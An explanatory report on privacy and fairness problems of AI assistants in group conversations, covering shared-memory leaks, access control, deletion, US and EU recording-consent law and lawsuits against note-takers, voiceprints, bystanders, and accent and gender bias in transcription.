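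lift(*y*, *p*) = sim(*y*, *p*) − sim(*y*₀, *p*),

where sim measures similarity in meaning and *y*₀ is a reference answer to the same question. Subtracting the second term allows for the topic, since any answer about cooking will resemble a cook's profile. A reply counts as correct if its lift is higher for the person who asked than for the other person. Guessing would score 50%. The pooled assistant scored 35.7%, and the assistant with separate memories and a prepared profile of each person scored 60.3%, or 61.3% if it updated the profiles as it went.

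Al-Ratrout and colleagues conclude that knowing who is speaking is the critical component, but their results don't quite establish this. The better assistant had profiles prepared in advance as well as separate memories. When it had to build the profiles from conversation alone, it reached only 41% after twenty turns, so the prepared profiles probably accounted for much of the improvement.

The 61.3% score measures how personal the replies were more than how often the assistant mixed up people's histories. Each person was correctly identified throughout this test, and the model had no access to the other person's memory, so the score does not mean that the assistant mixed people up in the other 38.7% of replies.

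How often a system in a real home mixes up people's histories would depend mainly on how well it matches voices. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested voice matching separately on fifty recordings of five synthetic voices, and it made no mistakes. Real homes have siblings who sound alike, people with colds, and televisions, all of which could make matching harder. Chen and colleagues discuss a case where similar-sounding people getting at the owner's information had been a problem, and they found no test of whether speaker verification would stop it.

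Matching a speaker to the wrong profile also does more lasting damage than confusing speakers in a live conversation. AFA replaces profile entries when new information contradicts them, so if it mistook a grandson for his grandmother, it could overwrite her preferences with his as well as tell him about her plans. When the match is doubtful, it would be safer to answer without personal memory and save nothing.

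### Storage behind separate accounts

People with separate, correctly labelled accounts can still receive each other's information if the underlying software doesn't distinguish between them. A cache, for instance, saves a recent result under a key so that a program doesn't have to compute it again. Suppose the key is just the text of the question. One employee asks "How much leave do I have left?" and the cache saves "twelve days". When a second employee asks the same question, the program returns the first employee's saved answer. Adding each user's identifier to the key would prevent this.

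The application in the shared-cache case that Chen and colleagues report was designed for one person on their own computer, where a single cache was harmless. If someone deployed it on a cloud server, two people's sessions would use the same cache. Telling the model to respect privacy would not fix this fault, because the model may have no way to determine whose data the cache returned.

In the same study, Sen and Liu look for these faults with user-scoped taint analysis, which marks one user's data and follows it through the program, including caches and retrieval systems, to see whether it can reach another user. Developers can then find a fault before it exposes anyone's information. But the analysis can flag paths that the program never takes. Someone also still has to decide which flows are legitimate, because in a team that shares notes on purpose, plenty of data should pass between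 users.

### Using only what every recipient may see

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a stricter rule. Before a document reaches the model, the software checks that everyone who will receive the output has permission to read it. In the team's channel, the model wouldn't receive a file that the guest can't open, even when the manager asks about it. If the assistant is only drafting a message for someone to approve, it could ask for that person's consent instead.

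Withholding a document from the model is more secure than instructing the model to keep it private, since a model can't reveal a document it never received. Filters that inspect the finished reply can miss disguised information. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, a reply suggesting a meeting on May 7 secretly conveys revenue of $7 million.

The obvious drawback is that adding one guest reduces the information the assistant can use for everybody. The same trade-off arises when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents. Bhatt and colleagues would restrict such a model to people who are allowed to read every document in its training data.

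Suppose a team has five employees and one guest. All six people can read 20 documents, the five employees can read 70, and the manager alone can read 100. One way to choose which set to train the assistant on is to multiply the number of documents in each set by the number of people who can read them all, which gives 120, 350 and 100. The company would train on the 70 documents because that set scores highest, and the assistant would use a general model whenever the guest took part. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses a method based on this idea.

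Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much the rule reduces usefulness. The rule's guarantee also depends on accurate access lists, and they leave incorrect and changing permissions to future work. Permission to read something also doesn't make it appropriate to mention. The manager may be allowed to open leave records but not want them quoted in an answer about Thursday's rota.

### The identity data this requires

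Most of these safeguards tie information to a person, which means storing more data about people. Chen and colleagues recommend that assistants keep each fact, preference and instruction attached to whoever supplied it, but raise this objection themselves. A remark that would otherwise have become anonymous in a summary can still be traced to the person who made it. With AFA, even a visitor who speaks to the device once may leave a voice embedding behind.

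They reply that researchers should test for both problems by measuring how much extra identity data a system keeps, how many mistakes it prevents, and whether people can inspect, correct or limit the data. These tests are reasonable, but they would assess the trade-off without resolving it. A stronger reply is that an assistant with no record of who said what can't reliably delete one person's information when that person asks.

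The objection is stronger for some systems than others. A chat channel already shows who wrote each message, so an ownership label adds little information. A kitchen speaker has to collect extra voice data to identify who is speaking, which it doesn't need to know for requests such as setting a timer. Tying memory to a channel, as Anthropic does, avoids some of this identification.

### A summary after someone deletes their messages

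Suppose a team member leaves the company and deletes their messages from the channel. The manager then asks the assistant for a summary of last month's chat. In one deleted message, the member had warned that a supplier would be late, so the team postponed the launch. In another, the member had said they missed two meetings because of a divorce, and two colleagues replied with sympathy.

Deleting the original messages may leave other records, such as the assistant's notes, a search index, a cached summary and the colleagues' replies. Chen and colleagues found that deletion and redaction in shared memory did not always work consistently for different users. Access control doesn't help much here, because the manager was entitled to read the messages when they appeared and could still read a note that kept the channel's permissions.

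For deletion to work, the assistant must record which messages each note came from. When someone deletes a message, the software can then discard every note that depended on it, rebuild those notes from the remaining messages, and clear the index and cache. This takes more storage and computing. If the company has fine-tuned a model on the channel, it may have to withdraw or retrain the model, since deleting a note does not remove what the model learned.

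The manager's summary can still report the postponement if other people's messages mention it. It should leave out the divorce, even though the sympathetic replies are still there. The supplier's delay is harder, because the team has a legitimate interest in knowing why it changed its plans. If a colleague repeated the warning, the assistant can use that message. Otherwise it should say that the remaining messages don't explain the decision, without guessing at the reason. A legal right to erasure, or an employer's duty to keep records, could change what the company has to do.

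*GateMem* (2026) comes close to testing this situation. Its 91 long conversations among several people contain 2,218 checks of whether an assistant remains useful, respects access rules, and keeps deleted information from resurfacing. The researchers found that these goals consistently conflicted across the memory systems and models they tested. An assistant that discarded everything from the month would pass the deletion check but be useless to the manager, while one that kept detailed notes would write a better summary but might mention the divorce. Teams can avoid some of this conflict by recording important decisions, and the business reasons for them, in a separate document at the time.

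## Recording people who did not choose the assistant

A person who talks to an assistant alone has switched it on and, at least formally, accepted the provider's terms. In a group, one person can switch on an assistant that then processes what everyone says. For example, if a manager adds an AI note-taker to a team's weekly call, it also transcribes a guest who has no account, has not read the terms and may not know which company receives the recording.

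Whether it is fair to record a guest depends on notice, consent and a real chance to refuse. Notice means the guest knows that an assistant is recording, who runs it and what will happen to the recording. A real chance to refuse means the guest can say no without losing something they need, such as the meeting itself. A bot in the list of participants gives some notice, but a guest who sees it and doesn't object has not consented. A job applicant who clicks "accept" to enter a recorded interview has consented, but had little chance to refuse.

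A recording notice can also fail to say who will receive the recording and how they will use it. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a woman's call to a Chipotle restaurant. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but she alleges that nothing told her a separate AI company would receive the conversation and keep it to improve its models. Someone who agrees to a recording for the restaurant's purposes has not clearly agreed to that use.

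### Whose agreement counts in the United States

A guest who sues a note-taking company in an American federal court typically argues that:

- the company captured the conversation while it was happening;
- the company was a third party to the conversation, rather than a tool of the host;
- the guest did not agree;
- the host's agreement was not enough;
- the capture injured the guest in a way the court can recognise.

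The host's consent is often enough to make recording a conversation legal. The federal Wiretap Act, which Congress updated in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, generally permits an interception if one party to the conversation consents. Many states have the same rule, but California requires everyone's consent. Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) prohibits unauthorised interception of communications in transit, and Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication without the consent of all parties.

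People on a video call may be in different states. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a firm's staff in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough, had recorded calls with clients in California. The California Supreme Court applied California's all-party consent rule to those calls. A host in a one-party state therefore can't safely ignore where the guest is.

Under an exception to the federal rule, one party's consent doesn't protect an interception made for the purpose of committing a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). Guests argue that the note-taking company had such a purpose and that the host's consent therefore doesn't protect it.

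Plaintiffs face a difficulty because the wrong they complain of is usually the recording itself. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) reports that the court in a 2026 case about a healthcare provider required a wrongful act "separate and secondary" to acquiring the information. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception* describes two contrary California decisions, which let claims proceed because the interception itself was allegedly an invasion of privacy. The law firm considers those decisions wrong.

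There is a good argument for the narrow reading. If a recording's illegality could itself count as the wrongful purpose, almost any recording that broke California's all-party rule would also break federal law, and the one-party rule would have little effect there. But a company may also record people for a further purpose, such as building a file of their voices without permission. A court could treat that as a separate wrong without abolishing the one-party rule.

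### Tool or third party

When a host records a call on a tape recorder, nobody thinks the manufacturer of the recorder has eavesdropped. A note-taking company wants courts to see its software in the same way. California's federal courts have used two tests to decide. Under the extension test, the company is an extension of its customer unless it uses the conversation for purposes of its own. Under the capability test, it is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The tests disagree about only one kind of company:

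| What the company does with the conversation | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot reuse it | Tool | Tool |
| Could reuse it, but does not | Tool | Third party |
| Reuses it, for instance to train models | Third party | Third party |

Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) covers a case in which a judge chose the capability test. A customer phoned Domino's, and the call went through the servers of ConverseNow, which supplies the voice assistant. The customer's claim would probably have passed the stricter test too. According to Wilson Sonsini, the judge cited ConverseNow's own website and privacy policy, which described a "self-learning system" that processes millions of live conversations a month. In another case, discussed in Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools*, the court found it enough that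 a vendor had access to the data and could have used it for training.

Training on conversations doesn't always make a company liable. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), patients' calls to a dental company went through a phone service that used AI to analyse them. The court applied the federal act's exemption for some equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work. Inside Class Actions reports that the court considered refining the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds no bright-line rule in the early decisions, some of which favour plaintiffs and others defendants.

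### Otter, Granola and Google

Three lawsuits in the Northern District of California test different parts of the guest's argument.

| Company | What the plaintiffs allege | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai | Its bot records people who never agreed, and the company trains models on what they say | August 2026: interception, eavesdropping and voiceprint claims go ahead; the judge dismissed several others |
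| Granola | Its software transcribes calls without any visible bot | No ruling on the merits as of October 2026 |
| Google | It switched on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet | July 2026: dismissed for lack of standing; the plaintiffs then amended their complaint |

The Otter case combines four suits from 2025. Justin Brewer, the lead plaintiff, never had an Otter account and alleges that another participant's bot recorded him on a call. Otter replied that it merely provides a service to the account holder. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Judge Eumi Lee let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models.

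Some accounts of the order overstate what the judge could have decided. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) says the judge held that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. But the judge was ruling on Otter's request to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Otter did what they allege.

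According to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, the judge also accepted, for now, that the tortious-purpose exception might apply, which was a setback for the narrow reading. One day earlier, Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) had called the exception a significant hurdle for the similar federal claim against Granola. Other judges need not follow the Otter ruling, and an appeals court could still reject it.

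The judge dismissed the computer-access claims because the plaintiffs had shown no loss of the kind those laws require. The invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider. Calling a conversation "private" or "sensitive" without describing what it was about was not enough. A guest who sues may therefore have to disclose part of a confidential conversation to show that it was confidential.

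The possible damages are large for a company with many users. O'Connell puts them at $5,000 per violation under CIPA and, under the federal act, the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day. O'Connell also argues that companies that use note-takers risk the same damages. This is plausible because Section 632 applies to whoever makes the recording, but no Otter customer was a defendant in this case.

Granola's software captures sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no bot joins the call. The plaintiffs quote its website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola can post a message in the meeting chat and put a watermark on the user's video, but each customer has to turn these features on. Barnes & Thornburg considers the facts worse for Granola than for Otter, because a guest who sees a bot can at least object or leave.

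Granola states that it doesn't record or save audio, which protects against some later uses of a person's voice. This probably doesn't defeat the interception claim, because Section 631 also covers learning the contents of a communication, and software that transcribes a call does that whether or not it keeps the audio.

The case against Google, *Thele v. Google*, failed on the more basic issue of standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury. The plaintiffs claimed that Gemini "could have" gathered financial, medical or other information, but as Wen explains, they did not identify any personal data that it had accessed or used. The Otter plaintiffs, by contrast, alleged that the company had recorded and retained their conversations. Judge Lee found this a plausible injury, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

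The judge in *Thele* also reasoned, in refusing an order against Google, that the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. That is fair for account holders but would not apply to a guest, who can't change the settings of somebody else's account. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint in August 2026, again alleging that Google had secretly enabled Gemini to scan emails, messages and video chats, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026).

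### Voiceprints

Some note-takers name the speakers in a transcript using voiceprints, which are stored records of people's voices like the embeddings in AFA. Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to tell people in writing before it collects their voiceprints and to publish a policy on how long it keeps them. The company must also obtain a written release, which a host probably cannot sign for a guest.

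ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) describes an allegation that Otter uses voiceprints to identify speakers across meetings. Plaintiffs in Illinois have made similar claims about the speaker recognition in Fireflies.ai, another note-taker. If the allegations are right, these tools can recognise a guest's voice on later calls with other people, which affects the guest much more than appearing in one transcript.

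A system could give speakers only anonymous labels and delete the voice data when the call ends, but it is uncertain whether the Illinois law would still apply. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a judge let an Illinois woman's claim against Meta continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her.

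In another voiceprint case, a California judge dismissed a man's claims over Facebook because he had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. A guest has not signed up, so a note-taking company can't use that defence against them. People without accounts therefore have stronger legal claims than users, although they have fewer controls.

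### European law

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recording as personal data if someone can identify the people in it. Article 6 requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and consent is one of six. A company can instead rely on its legitimate interests if it needs the recording for a genuine purpose and the interests of the people recorded do not override its own. A team that could manage with a written list of decisions may struggle to show that it needed a full recording. Under this basis, a host can sometimes record a guest who has not agreed, as long as the host tells the guest, who can then object under Article 21.

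National law can be stricter than the GDPR. Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to record another person's privately spoken words without authority, so a legitimate interest under the GDPR may not be enough to make recording lawful there.

When a company relies on consent, people must give it freely and be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, doubts that employees can usually refuse their employer freely (*Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*). If a manager opens a call by asking whether anyone minds being recorded, the team's silence is poor evidence of consent. The rules are stricter for health information and for voiceprints used to identify people, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects as special categories of data.

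#### Who is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. A processor acts only on the controller's instructions. If the manager's employer wants notes of the call, the employer is normally the controller and the note-taking company is its processor. But under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself why to process the data becomes a controller for that processing. A company that trains its own models on the guest's words would therefore need its own legal basis for that training. This rule is similar to the American extension test, since under both a company no longer counts as a mere tool when it uses the conversation for its own purposes.

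The regulation does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so a family that asks a kitchen speaker for recipes doesn't have to write a privacy notice for visitors. Under Recital 18, however, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing.

The household exemption also has limits for individuals. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street could not rely on it. The case concerned a fixed camera and an earlier law with the same exemption. Recording strangers all day with a pendant seems at least as far from a household activity, but recording one conversation with a friend at home is much more likely to qualify.

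The Board's *Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants* cover shared devices. They distinguish between registered, non-registered and accidental users, and call for companies to inform all of them. A company that discovers it has processed someone's speech by accident should check whether it has a legal basis for each purpose and delete the data if it does not. The guidelines also recommend filtering out background voices. They were written before assistants based on large language models were common in meetings, but these recommendations apply just as well to a note-taker.

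#### One sentence about two people

Suppose a team member says on the call, "I stopped relying on the guest's figures after the March mistake." The sentence is personal data about both people because it records the team member's opinion and describes the guest's work. The Court of Justice accepted in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, that an examiner's comments can be information about both the candidate and the examiner.

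The guest may ask for a copy of it under Article 15, but that right must not adversely affect the rights of others. The employer would have to weigh the guest's interest in knowing about the criticism against the team member's interest in having spoken in confidence. The employer might disclose the criticism without naming the team member, but in a group of six this would do very little to hide who made it.

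The team member may want the sentence erased while the guest wants it kept as evidence in a dispute over the contract. Article 17 exempts data from erasure where it is necessary for legal claims. If neither person needs it for a claim, the regulation gives no formula for choosing between them. A note-taker that records only "the team will check the March figures" avoids most of the conflict, because it keeps the decision and omits the remark about the guest.

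### Speakers in the home and microphones on the body

A video call at least has a list of participants. Visitors to a home may not notice a smart speaker, and people on a train have no reason to know that a stranger's glasses can record.

A smart speaker normally sends sound to the company only after it detects a wake word, such as the assistant's name, but it sometimes mistakes other sounds for one. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television programmes to popular speakers, twice. They observed up to about one false activation an hour, and on some devices a tenth of these lasted at least ten seconds. If ordinary conversation also triggered a speaker about once an hour, a visitor who stayed for three hours might be present for about three false activations. Devices have changed since 2020 and conversation differs from television, so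 this figure illustrates the problem but may not be accurate for homes today.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed some claims over such recordings by Google Assistant and let others continue in *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* (2021). A user has since made the same allegation about his Meta glasses, claiming that they recorded several conversations although he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that plaintiffs in a separate case, who allege that Meta trains AI on videos from the glasses, have added claims for bystanders. The claims in both Meta cases are only allegations so far.

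For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 people who owned smart speakers and 17 who did not. Many non-owners saw little use for the speakers or distrusted the companies behind them. Owners expressed few privacy concerns and rarely used the privacy controls. This is a problem for visitors, because the people who worry most about the device cannot mute it.

For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014) interviewed 31 people in cafés near a researcher who was wearing a mock-up of such glasses. Most were indifferent or negative about the glasses. Many wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording them, and some were interested in a device that would block recording. The interviews took place years before glasses came with AI assistants that can transcribe and summarise speech, so attitudes may have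 changed in either direction.

The wearer of a recording device can ask a friend for permission to record, but this doesn't work in a crowded café. For passers-by, it matters more that the device discards their speech than that the wearer asks their permission.

### Safeguards and the host's goodwill

The safeguards differ a good deal in how much they rely on the host. One that the host has to switch on does little for a guest whose host is careless or wants to record in secret.

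| Safeguard | Does it depend on the host? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Visible bot | No, if the company builds it in | Guests who dial in by phone can't see it |
| Chat message or watermark | Yes, where it is off by default | The guest may miss it |
| Spoken announcement | Only if the host can disable it | People who join late don't hear it |
| Pause button for everyone | No | The software has already captured earlier speech |
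| Filtering out other voices | Often, if the user has to enable it | The user may repeat what the guest said |
| Processing on the device | Mostly the company's choice | The host still has a transcript |
| No training on guests' speech | Yes, where the account holder must opt out | The host still has a transcript |

Otter's privacy policy leaves consent to the host by making customers responsible for obtaining it from the "co-workers, friends or other third parties" whose conversations they record. The plaintiffs object that few participants see the policy, and that customers may not realise they have this duty. ZwillGen suggests that a company whose product needs other people's consent should obtain it itself, or make the product unusable until someone has. For example, a note-taker could wait to record until each person on the call had pressed a button to consent.

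That design protects guests best, but it lets one person stop everybody else from having notes. The team might reasonably prefer to have the software transcribe only the people who agreed, or to have someone take notes by hand. Hosts would also need to avoid making the button a condition of entry, because guests would again have no real chance to refuse.

Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* notes that some systems let all participants pause or stop the transcription, while others reserve these controls for the host or subscriber. According to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*, Brewer argued in his complaint against Otter that the company had deliberately left out controls for all participants, since its rivals offered them. Those rival products at least show that the feature is practical.

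A right to pause can harm someone whom the recording would have protected. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, lost her job on a video call in February 2025. Clifford Chance describes how the note-taker Fireflies.ai kept recording after she left and then sent her the transcript, in which one of the remaining people hoped her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She has since sued for sex discrimination.

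The people who stayed on that call were presumably unaware that she would read their words, so the software failed them in the way this section has described, but it also gave her evidence she could not otherwise have had. A product could log that somebody paused the recording without keeping what they said during the pause. Such a log would not have preserved the remark, but people could see that part of the meeting was missing.

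#### Removing other people's voices

Filtering is most useful for a wearable or smart speaker, which needs only its user's words. Google's *VoiceFilter* (2019), for example, uses one neural network to turn a short sample of the user's voice into an embedding. A second network compares incoming sound with the embedding and produces a mask that suppresses sound that isn't the user's voice. In recordings where another person spoke at the same time, the mask reduced the word error rate from 55.9% to 23.4%.

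Those figures measure how well a speech recogniser understood the user, not how much of the other person's speech remained audible, which is what would concern a bystander. The recogniser's error rate was about 11% on the user's voice without interference, so the mask left some damage or some of the other voice behind. Newer filters are probably better, but a privacy test should still count how many of the bystander's words get through the filter.

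Filtering needs a voice sample only from the user, so the company need not store a voiceprint of anyone else. The device must still briefly process a bystander's voice to reject it. If it does this locally and immediately discards the result, the bystander loses very little privacy.

Filtering the guest out of a meeting transcript would leave half a conversation, and it might not keep the guest's information private. If the guest says that their company is about to lay off staff and the manager replies, "So the layoffs will delay you until June," the transcript still reveals the layoffs. Notes that omit the guest also can't record what the guest promised to do, which may be the reason for taking notes.

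#### Keeping speech away from the vendor

Transcribing on the host's own computer keeps the guest's words from the note-taking company. A company that never receives the words and cannot use them is hard to describe as a third party under either California test. The host may still need everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and the guest may care more about what the manager does with the transcript than about what a distant company does.

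A promise not to train on guests' speech has a similar limit, but it prevents a use of their data that is hard to undo. Granola trains on anonymised meeting data by default on its free and business plans. Its customers can opt out, but guests can't. Granola also acknowledges that it can't extract data from a model after training, and can't guarantee that it didn't use a customer's data before they opted out. Excluding people without accounts from training by default would opt them out, which they have no setting to do themselves. The company would lose some training data, but the host would not be affected.

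Organisations can also ban an assistant for all their members. UC Today reports that the University of Washington, Chapman University and the University of California, Riverside have banned the note-taker Read AI from their Zoom and Teams environments. An administrator's block doesn't rely on each host to keep the assistant out. It works less well against software such as Granola, which doesn't have to join the meeting, unless the organisation also controls what people install on their computers.

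### The guest who notices after ten minutes

The guest joins the team's call late and misses the manager's remark about taking notes. Ten minutes in, after describing their company's money troubles, they notice a participant called "Notetaker" but say nothing because they want the contract.

In California, the guest may have agreed to the rest of the recording by staying. The court in *Kearney* suggested that a business could comply by telling people at the start that it intended to record, since anyone who objected could end the conversation. But the guest didn't know about the recording for the first ten minutes, and later silence is weak evidence of consent to that part. In the EU, the manager's employer should have informed the guest when the recording began. The guest can't tell from a bot's name in a list who keeps the transcript, for how long, or why.

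The guest can bring a legal claim afterwards, but they need a way to stop being recorded during the call. If they ask the manager to stop recording, everyone will know they regret what they said, and if they leave, they might lose the contract. A pause button helps only if guests can use it without embarrassment. Many will not press it if the software announces "The guest has paused the recording".

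A better note-taker would show a short notice to each person who joins and transcribe nothing they say until they respond. If it had transcribed a guest without doing this, it would let them pause the note-taker without giving a name, and ask them privately whether to keep or delete what they had already said. Deletion would have to cover the summary and anything the assistant had stored from it, as with the deleted messages in the previous section. The company would also need to keep new recordings out of training for some days, because a deletion request that arrives after training comes too late.

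If the recording were deleted, the manager and everyone else on the call would still remember the money troubles, but the guest chose to tell them. Deletion would restore the situation the guest thought they were in, where six people heard the remark and no software kept it.

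## Unequal treatment by accent, gender and group

An AI assistant may serve some participants in a group conversation worse than others, even when everyone has agreed to be recorded. This is demographic bias when the difference is related to characteristics such as accent, gender, age, race or disability. The assistant may transcribe one person less accurately, leave that person's ideas out of the summary, credit those ideas to somebody else, give the person less chance to speak, or make a plan that ignores what they want.

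When someone uses an assistant alone, an error rate describes how well it works for them. In a group, differences between participants' error rates also matter, because everyone shares one set of notes and often one decision. If the software mishears only one of six colleagues, because of that person's accent, the notes look reliable to the other five, and the missing proposals are all that colleague's. If it misheard all six equally often, the notes would still be poor, but everyone would have a reason to distrust them.

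### How a misheard word becomes a task

The word error rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words spoken.

On the team's call, the colleague with the accent says, "I can't finish the tests by Friday, so we shouldn't launch until someone checks the supplier's figures again next week." The transcript reads, "I can finish the tests by Friday, so we should launch, and then someone checks the figures again next week." The software has substituted three words ("can", "should" and "and"), deleted "supplier's" and inserted "then", so the error rate is (3 + 1 + 1)/20, or 25%. Another team member offers, in twenty words, to write to the supplier, and the software gets one word wrong, a rate of 5%. The combined rate is 6/40, or 15%, which doesn't show that the software made five times as many errors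 for the first speaker as for the second.

The assistant then writes a summary from the transcript. It lists the colleague as supporting the launch and, in the action items, as finishing the tests by Friday. It lists the other person's task correctly. On Friday the colleague seems to have broken a promise, and the team has launched without checking the supplier's figures. If the software had dropped five unimportant words instead, the error rate would have been the same 25%, but the summary would probably have been right. A fair test should therefore also count errors in names, numbers and negations.

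Transcription errors can also make people think less of the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 people one-minute talks by South Asian men, using AI to give the same man either an American or an Indian accent. Captions with realistic errors, taken from Google Meet, lowered the speaker's average rating from 3.98 to 3.48 out of 5 with the Indian accent, and from 3.88 to 3.43 with the American one. The penalty was about the same for both accents, but someone whose accent causes more errors would suffer it more often. Colleagues who know the speaker may be more inclined to blame the software than these strangers were.

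### Whose words the software gets wrong

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) lists this among the risks that companies disclosed neither before nor after the finding. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports similar gaps among English speakers in the Pacific Northwest, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people:

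| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian American | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| ChicanX (Mexican American) | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the product. Amazon's system made fewer errors for every group than Apple's made for Caucasian Americans. A team that switched from Apple's to Amazon's would get more accurate notes for everyone, but its Mexican American members would still have almost twice the error rate of their Caucasian American colleagues.

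Some newer models seem to have narrowed the gap. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech language models, which take in sound directly, and found that most performed about equally well across accents, genders and age groups. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026), two of the three models had error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% on each of six accents, but the recordings were short questions in cloned voices. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) used 129 hours of role-played customer calls in fourteen English accents and found a large gap between the best and worst accents, even for models with good averages. This result is more relevant here because long conversations are closer to a meeting.

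The evidence on gender is mixed. Most of the studies reviewed in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found that the software made more errors for women than for men. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) measured errors in individual speech sounds and found similar rates for men and women in three datasets. An average by gender can also hide a higher error rate in a smaller group. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites a test of four American dialects in which the software did worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

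Age differences are clearer. According to *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, systems usually do best for adults, less well for older people and teenagers, and worst for children, which matters for a speaker shared by a family. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, reports that voice assistants often fail badly for people who stutter, though that evidence comes from people talking to an assistant alone. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words, such as "um", and people speaking a second language use such fillers more than twice as often as native speakers. Leaving fillers out usually makes notes tidier, but it can remove the only sign that a person doubts what they are agreeing to.

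Transcription software struggles with meetings whoever is speaking. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested seven transcription systems on meetings and found error rates of 30% to 39% even without added noise. For six of the seven, missing words made up 72% to 84% of the errors. A missing word usually leaves no trace, so readers are less likely to notice it than a wrong word, which often looks odd. The paper does not break these results down by accent or gender, so we can't tell whether the systems dropped some groups' words more often than others'.

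#### Telling the speakers apart

Speaker diarization can also misattribute some people's words more often than others'. *MS-Bench* (2026) found that wrong attributions were more common when voices were similar or speakers changed rapidly. A person's risk may therefore depend on who else is present. On a call with one woman and five men with similar voices, the system might identify the woman easily but confuse the men, leaving an unreliable record of which man promised what. The reverse could happen in a team with one man and several women with similar voices.

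Differences between groups may also come from how people talk to each other. Seyfarth, Srinivasan and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Speaker-conversation factorial designs for diarization error analysis*, remixed recordings to vary the voices and the structure of the conversation separately. Their basic system had large gaps by gender and language, which came mainly from conversation structure rather than the voices. Adding more women's voices to the training data might not fix such a problem.

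Most tests still cover few languages. *Indic DiarBench* (2026) began to fill the gap for Indian languages with meetings among 485 speakers from 189 districts.

### Better training, confidence marks and corrections

Developers can train the software on more varied speech. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* cites evidence that even artificially altered copies of standard speech improved recognition of other kinds of speech. *Beyond WER* describes another method, adding a small trainable module, or adapter, for each accent. In one test, this worked better than either using a single adapter for everyone or retraining the whole model. In a meeting, however, the software would have to pick an adapter for each speaker, and the wrong one could make that person's transcript worse.

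Reporting error rates for each group would at least let buyers see gaps in accuracy before choosing an AI note-taker. A company can improve a single average by getting better only at accents it already handles well, if speakers with those accents make up most of the test.

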